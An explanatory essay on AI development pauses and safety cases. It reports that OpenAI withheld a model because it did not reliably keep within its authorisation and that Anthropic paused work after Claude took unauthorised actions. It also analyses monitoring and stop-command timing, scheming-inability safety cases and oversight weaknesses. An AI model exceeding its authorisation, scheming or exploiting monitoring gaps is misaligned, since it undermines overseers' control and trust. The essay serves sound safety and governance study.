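OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Reuters report at the end of September that cited the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A gate that measured only the model's abilities would have missed this failure of behaviour.

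### From emergency stops to standing controls

In November, OpenAI described how it now manages risk from training to release. According to IT之家, the company concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it could not rely on isolation alone to control very capable models. It now asks for safety cases that give stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this slows releases, but expects it to give more confidence that going ahead is safe.

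Once employees start using a model, they can give it wider access to the internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. A rule that stopped only training would allow this use to continue. The September pause avoided this gap by also covering internal use of frontier models.

OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command. If the August procedures still apply, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour before anyone gives the command, so speeding up human decisions could save more time than speeding up the control.

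### Anthropic's partial halts

Anthropic paused less of its work than OpenAI did. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents that it disclosed in July, and briefly stopped its own tests of such models. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings used to train models, for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the time it disclosed these pauses, around the start of September.

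Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its own pause had probably begun by then, since it followed the July incidents and lasted several weeks. Anthropic may have thought the two pauses too different to compare, and its own was narrower. Still, a reviewer who counted pauses from public statements in mid-August would have missed Anthropic's, and there may be other undisclosed pauses.

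### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

These halts came about six months after Anthropic gave up its formal commitment to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

The promise had an exception from the start, as Williams and Freund explain in their assessment for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to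 regulate.

Under Version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic starts from a lower level of safeguards than before and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors had weaker ones. For example, Anthropic had committed to meeting RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting a model's weights from theft by hostile states, at a future level of capability. It now recommends that standard for the whole industry instead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

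In exchange, Anthropic promises a public roadmap of safety goals. It will grade its own progress on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. It also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. These reports must explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If part of the justification is that other companies' models are already dangerous, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

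Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. One is the displacement argument, that a pause by one developer alone could leave the world less safe. The other is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

The second reason is sound, but an outside measurer, or a rule requiring safeguards in cases of doubt, would also have helped. The new policy also keeps some of the old incentive. A company that would have to publish a report calling its own model unacceptably risky will be tempted to call the risk acceptable. The temptation should be weaker, though, because publishing the report is less of a burden than halting.

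Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have honoured the commitment and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment but used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They prefer the third option, which is to drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks. They also praise a new promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards when the costs are comparable.

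They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny, perhaps from regulators, and a report that admits to high risk will draw less. Other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outsiders review the reports only in narrow circumstances.

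Other critics focus on trust. Some complain that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was more binding than the exception allowed. Others say the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, and that the company broke it. The two groups disagree about what the old text meant, but either complaint gives people a reason to discount the new promises. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem for its retreat should campaign harder for regulation.

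### Whether a lone pause is futile

Williams and Freund accept the change partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to honour the old commitment. The events of the summer make that kind of pessimism less convincing. OpenAI had committed to halt development at the Critical level, and it stopped some work when Astra might have reached that level. Anthropic also stopped some training, though it no longer had such a commitment. Both companies were willing to pause briefly without any agreement that obliged the other to do the same.

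OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the futility claim, which is that a developer cannot stop alone and stay competitive. OpenAI stopped for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, and it remained a leading developer after both pauses. It also did safety work during the pauses that it might otherwise have put off.

But Anthropic's argument is mainly about longer pauses. Suppose a developer had to halt until it reached RAND Security Level 4, and this took 18 months. The pause would be about 50 times as long as OpenAI's September pause, and rivals could easily overtake the developer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has tried a pause like this.

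OpenAI's August pause is also an imperfect example of a company pausing alone. Anthropic was probably holding back some of its training in the same weeks, but because of its own incidents rather than any agreement. Both companies continued a great deal of other work, and Axios remarked at the time that neither was stopping.

A short pause could also help by influencing others. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled that the risks were serious, and could have led to collective action. Talk of "pacing" AI development did spread through the industry during 2026, and all the frontier companies signed a letter about it. However, the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents would have alarmed people even if OpenAI had never paused, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's pause contributed.

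### OpenAI's call for shared standards

OpenAI now describes the problem much as Anthropic does, but differs on whether to act alone. According to *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot commit unilaterally to its industry-wide recommendations. Altman was stating an intention, though, and didn't say how long OpenAI would stop alone or what it would give up.

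OpenAI made its proposals more specific over the autumn. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the day after the September incident, calls for common measurements and a common way to report incidents. In another September statement, OpenAI said it would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how to slow or stop development. It also planned to work on voluntary standards with other developers, whether or not governments helped.

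OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, goes further and supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the limits would change as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to concern how well people can monitor a model and suggests measuring progress with perplexity and other tests.

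This is close to Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, under which a developer should make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Anthropic thinks the best way to enforce them is for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Both companies also want common rules so that a careful developer doesn't fall behind less careful competitors.

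Both proposals are also incomplete. Anthropic says it can't yet give highly specific detail on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal leaves open both the first threshold and how to pass the check. Until someone settles these details, a developer can support the standards without knowing whether they would have stopped any of its own models. A reviewer could ask each company what its proposal would have required for a past model, such as Astra in August.

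A developer can also use a call for common standards as an excuse for waiting. OpenAI has paused twice, which makes that suspicion less reasonable in its case, but a stronger test would be whether it paused again if its rivals refused to sign.

### Safety work that the pauses interrupted

Some of the work that stopped was safety work. OpenAI said in August that safety and alignment workloads would be the first to move to its new environments, which implies that the pause had interrupted some of them. The September pause covered evaluations and internal use of frontier models, so researchers may have temporarily lost some of their tests and tools. However, OpenAI kept using its models to test containment.

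Anthropic's halt of external cybersecurity evaluations is a clearer case. Outside testers help a developer find out what an unreleased model can do. If such a test endangers other companies, stopping it may be right, but the developer then knows less about its model. If it normally tests a model every two weeks and skips three tests while training continues, the model will have trained for eight weeks between tests. A pause rule should therefore stop training whenever it stops the tests that keep the training safe, except for training needed to fix the problem.

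The sample framework's pause rule needs this clause too. It stops training when a model fails the gate, but doesn't cover what happens if the developer has to suspend the 100 tasks.

### The cost, by OpenAI's account

OpenAI says its stricter security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that the September pause hurt it competitively. It gives no figures for either. The security standards also involved a lot of engineering work that OpenAI might have needed without a pause, so a critic shouldn't attribute all of the cost and delays to the pause.

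The lasting safeguards may use more computing power than the pauses left idle. Monitoring adds roughly 20% overhead, which over a year equals up to 73 days of running the workloads it covers. The two pauses together lasted 25 days, and OpenAI could use some of the idle computers for other work. But lost time may matter more to a developer than lost computing power, especially if a rival releases a similar model first.

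### What a comparison would require

Nobody can know how many incidents OpenAI's pauses prevented, how long they delayed each model or how much business rivals gained, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Comparing incident counts before and after a pause does not solve this, because OpenAI widened its monitoring at the same time. Suppose the old monitors covered half of all runs and found 10 incidents, while the new ones cover every run and find 12. The count has risen, but if the unmonitored runs were like the others, the true number has fallen from about 20 to 12.

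A developer could make a fairer comparison by keeping a sealed copy of its old research environment. The same team could then test the old and new versions for the same length of time, with both disconnected from real systems. This would show how much the repairs had helped against that team, but not whether the developer needed to stop training while it made the repairs.

The delay from a pause is easier to estimate if the developer records a planned finish date for each run beforehand. If a paused run finishes 24 days late and similar runs without a pause finish 10 days late on average, the pause probably added about 14 days. That estimate would be rough with only one or two paused runs, because ordinary delays vary. To estimate what rivals gained, a reviewer would also need the rivals' plans, which they have little reason to share.

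## Testing the safety case behind a decision

A reviewer can examine the reasons a developer gives before releasing a model, stopping training or restarting it, even when nobody can measure what a pause achieved. A safety case sets out those reasons as a structured argument, with evidence. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why developing or deploying a system poses no unacceptable risk.

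### Claims, arguments and evidence

A common format for a safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "this model can't help a novice make a poison". Evidence is something people have observed, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. These parts form a tree, with one top-level claim and many pieces of evidence at the ends of the branches.

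A safety case shows that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), so the top-level claim must name that context. According to Long's *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), engineers usually draw a boundary around the parts they control, state the conditions in which the system should be safe, and mostly consider its intended use. This approach is awkward for a model that anyone can ask about anything. In the sample framework, a safety case that covered only intended use would leave out the poisoner.

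Assurance 2.0, a method from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is stricter about the arguments. Whoever writes the safety case has to explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one and search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step in the case if they held. Some defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a chemist getting a working recipe out of the model. Others only remove the reason for believing it, such as the testers having used the wrong version of the model.

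The author can show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or assess the remaining risk and openly accept it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

A reviewer can also write a counter-case, a full argument for the opposite conclusion with its own claims and evidence. Several small doubts may or may not add up to a serious danger, and in a counter-case the reviewer has to explain how they do. This also gives the developer a specific argument to rebut.

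### A safety case for release

Suppose the developer in the sample framework wants to release the model that solved 15 of the 100 hazardous tasks. A short safety case might look like this:

- **Top-level claim:** Releasing this model won't help anyone make a weapon in the next six months.
- **Claim 1:** Anyone who needs a model's help to make a weapon needs it for at least 20 of the tasks.
- **Claim 2:** Users can't get the model to solve 20 of the tasks.
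- **Evidence for claim 2:** The model solved 15 in the official test.

If both smaller claims are true, the top-level claim follows. But suppose one method of making a weapon involves only 12 of the tasks. The model could solve those 12 and three others, for a score of 15. Claim 1 would then be false, because it is based only on the number of tasks solved, not on which tasks belong to the same method.

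The second defeater concerns the evidence. The test allowed one attempt at each task, but customers can try as often as they like. Suppose the model always solves 9 of the tasks and has a 20% chance of solving each of another 30 on any attempt. Its expected score is 9 + 30 × 0.2 = 15. With ten independent attempts at each task, the chance of solving each of the 30 rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, so a user could expect correct answers to about 36 tasks. This is an upper estimate, because a novice might not recognise the correct answers among the wrong ones. Even so, the official 15 is no longer good evidence for claim 2.

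The developer could repair the case by requiring the model to fail at least one essential task on every known route to a weapon, even after ten attempts. Someone would have to list the routes, and nobody could be sure the list was complete. The developer would have to state that doubt and say who had accepted it.

These defeaters invalidate the argument for release, but they don't show that the model is dangerous. To make that counter-case, the reviewer would need to show that the model can complete all 12 tasks on the short route when given repeated attempts. If the model failed one of those tasks on every attempt, the counter-case would no longer hold, but the developer would still need a better argument for release.

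### A safety case for pausing

The reviewer should also demand an argument that pausing is safe, because a failed case for release doesn't show that it is. The argument's top-level claim might be that halting training for 30 days and holding back the model won't cause unacceptable harm.

| Claim | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The halted run is in a safe state | Nobody knows who can copy the saved model | Restrict access and log every copy |
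| Customers have a safe alternative | The older model has a weakness that the new one fixes | Block the affected requests on the older model |
| The developer will restart carefully | Staff cut short the tests to make up for lost time | Fix the length of the tests before the pause |

Because of the older model's weakness, the developer can't assume that keeping it on sale is the safe choice. Suppose users make 10,000 requests for dangerous help each month, and the older model answers 1% of them while the new one would answer 0.1%. A month's pause then leads to 100 dangerous answers instead of 10. The pause may still be right, because 10 answers from a more capable model could do more harm than 100 from the older one.

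In an emergency, nobody has time to write a safety case. A developer could prepare one in advance for a stop of a few days, and write another only if it wants to extend the stop.

A decision not to pause also needs a supporting argument. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. The claim that staff followed them needs its own evidence.

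If the case for pausing and the case for continuing both fail, the developer still has to choose. It can compare the expected harms of each option, and the unanswered defeaters will show which of its estimates are least reliable.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It claimed that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The argument had two main steps:

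1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

DeepMind supported the first step with research literature and its own threat analysis, and the second with the model's results on test tasks. The words "at least one" may provide less margin of safety than they seem to, because the judgements that each ability is missing rest on similar tests, and a flaw in that kind of test could undermine both. If the two judgements were independent and DeepMind were 90% sure of each, it could be 99% sure that at least one ability was missing.

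Barrett and colleagues published their external review in April 2026. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

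The reviewers first studied the method. Each then read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the problems that the team later described in detail, and the more experienced reviewers found more of them. At the end, the team reread the notes and found several significant points it had not pursued. One was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be partly able to do it.

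After the first reading, the team checked what the safety case covered. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the near future but didn't say what would make it expire. The reviewers considered this a fundamental problem, because the case relies on models lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to give them some of these, such as situational awareness, which makes a model more useful.

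Next they built a model of the system, brainstormed ways it could cause severe harm, and worked out four of them in detail. They concluded that the harm could be severe, that many people and services might be exposed to it, and that it was uncertain whether anyone could control it. The safety case therefore needed very strong evidence.

Two reviewers then looked for defeaters in every step of the argument. Each took one branch and criticised the other's work. The team also looked for counter-examples to DeepMind's first step, which relied on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

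In two clear cases, someone with access to an important system caused serious damage without any stealth when the ordinary controls failed. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

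The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that they are weak evidence about deliberate sabotage. It would then have to explain why ordinary oversight would stop deliberate bad changes when it let through accidental ones.

To weigh the test results, the team asked how much more likely each would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that, in the sample framework, a harmless model has a 90% chance of passing the gate and a dangerous one has a 30% chance. If the developer initially puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 10%, a pass lowers this to about 3.6%. If a dangerous model had an 80% chance of passing, a pass would lower it only to about 9%.

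The reviewers rated the evidence on a five-point verbal scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tasks, and weak evidence for the broader claim that the model lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They gave these two ratings for both stealth and situational awareness.

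Finally, they wrote three counter-cases:

- **Tests:** The tests can't establish that the model lacks the abilities. DeepMind didn't prove that the model was trying its best, some of the tests overlapped, and it was unclear which tools and other additions the tested system included. The reviewers also argued that tests of behaviour alone can't justify such a critical decision.
- **Human oversight:** DeepMind didn't describe the oversight in practical terms, and its comparison with employees was weak. AI systems can work faster than people, produce more than people can check, and all fail in the same way. The people who check them may get tired of alerts or trust the machine too much.
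- **The product alone:** Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices require evidence about how an organisation works, as well as tests of what it makes. DeepMind's safety case covered only the model.

The main caveat is that the reviewers judged DeepMind's work by the standards for a deployment decision, but it may have been only a research paper. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment. If it was only research, DeepMind had less reason to publish a full analysis of hazards. Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind's unusually clear argument and say that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

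The review isn't an independent test of Assurance 2.0 either, because Bloomfield was one of the authors. No second team reviewed the same safety case without the method, so it is hard to know how much the method helped. The first reading suggests that a few experienced people could find many of the problems in a week or two. Barrett and colleagues add that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

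### Paperwork and confirmation bias

A safety case can also be worse than useless if it convinces people that someone has dealt with the danger. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, but left about 40% of the hazards open. In the Nimrod Review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. He concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

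Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, having the organisation's own staff write them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. A reviewer can look for the same problem at an AI developer by asking what the safety case changed. If it never delayed a release or led to a new safeguard, it may be only paperwork.

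Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, makes the related criticism that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends trying to show that it is unsafe, and Barrett and colleagues followed this advice.

But reviewers who set out to find faults can be biased too, and will probably find faults in any safety case. One way to check for this is to have them also review a case that other experts consider sound, just as the testers of a gate should submit some applicants who deserve to pass. If they condemn both cases equally, their verdict is only weak evidence against the first.

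### Experiments on devil's advocacy

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's plan. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together, which may help explain why organisations don't use the technique more.

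Real disagreement seems to work better than a devil's advocate. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared three kinds of devil's advocate with a person who actually held the minority view. The real dissenter did more than any of the devil's advocates to prompt good solutions from the others. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for their original view.

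Groups tend to choose information that supports the option they already prefer. In a 2002 study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that having members who really disagreed reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

These results suggest that a review team should include people who already doubt the safety case, and that members should record their views before discussing it. Barrett's team also recommends that members assess the case individually first, to avoid groupthink. A reviewer can also compare the separate lists to estimate how many defeaters everyone missed, as with two teams that search for loopholes. However, the experiments used short tasks and invented problems, while a safety review can last for months.

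### Putting numbers on confidence

Decision-makers might like to know how likely a safety case is to be right, but that depends partly on how its possible failures are related, which reviewers rarely know. Suppose the case has ten steps, all of which must hold, and the reviewers are 95% sure of each. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the steps all hold or fail together, it is 95%, and if no two can fail together, it is 50%. The same ten judgements are therefore consistent with any probability from 50% to 95%.

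In 2025 Barrett and a different group of co-authors tried to measure confidence in a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. They struggled to produce numbers, but the attempt helped them improve the case. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence in DeepMind's safety case also found the exercise valuable, but its outputs "not directly useful". Their team published no point estimates in its main text, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

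Reviewers could instead use words such as "weak" and "moderate", but two people can mean different things by them. A reviewer could at least name the weakest step and say what evidence would strengthen it, which an executive can act on more easily than an estimate of 60%.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, during its 11-day pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training. It wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability adds complexity, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

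According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines call for documents that explain how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. A different team member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.

The documents then go to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. This veto is a stronger check than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leadership can overrule. A reviewer should ask whether the chief executive can overrule a veto.

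The guidelines also contain two pause rules. A run stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a defeater, meaning a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

After a serious incident, OpenAI should investigate the cause, inform affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings. Internal oversight bodies can see the safety documents, and auditors should have enough access to check whether those documents are right. In September OpenAI was still putting these practices in place.

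thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines far better than current practice if OpenAI follows them fully, but wants the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. He doubts that the whole list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

The written dissent is a good idea, but the experiments suggest it will work better if its author really has doubts. People with doubts also need to feel safe expressing them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, around the time it published the guidelines. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had been one of the leaders of OpenAI's safety-case programme.

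OpenAI replied that the three researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the two statements. A reviewer could ask how many dissents employees have written, how many of those changed a training run, and whether the employees who wrote them still work at the company.

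### Reviewers with inside access

Outside reviewers don't depend on the developer for promotion, but they need its help to see the evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. Barrett and colleagues consider these reviews the closest work to their own, although their own team had only limited contact with the developer. In the first review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with some of the reasoning. Such disagreements are worth recording even when the reviewer accepts the decision, because the developer may reuse the argument for a more dangerous model.

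OpenAI has arranged a longer review with Apollo Research, one of its four outside evaluators. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is 24 person-months, six times as much as the review of DeepMind's safety case. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training didn't reward models for undermining their developer and that models haven't tried to do so during internal use.

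OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms are fairly good for readers, who will at least know where evidence is missing. But thezvi points out that Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, and that this arrangement gives them less.

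### Safety cases as a pause rule

Some people in the industry want safety cases to determine the pace of AI development. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model was safe to deploy, and halt development if it couldn't. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that this would stop companies too late. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A company could also do harm without deploying anything, for example if someone stole its research.

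OpenAI's guidelines partly meet these objections because they apply during training and cover containment. A safety case can also address the risk of theft. Westover's other main objection is harder to answer: nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of causing great harm is safe, so auditors will have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies press them for approval. He thinks companies will likely carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. The review of DeepMind's work gives this view some support, since one of the most explicit safety cases any developer had published still rested on weak evidence for its broadest claims.

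In principle, weak safety cases should lead to long pauses, because the company has to stop until it convinces the auditors. Westover also worries about long pauses, which could let an adversary get ahead and would delay the benefits of AI. Whether weak cases actually lead to pauses depends on who bears the burden of proof in practice. A reviewer could test this by giving the auditors a safety case with a serious planted flaw close to a release date and seeing whether they reject it.

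For now, Westover would prefer limits that don't require anyone to judge a safety case, such as a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, or a ban on using models less than six months old in that research. Auditors could check such limits more easily, but the limits would apply equally to careful and careless companies. A government could combine the two approaches by setting a fixed limit on the pace of research and requiring a safety case for each release.
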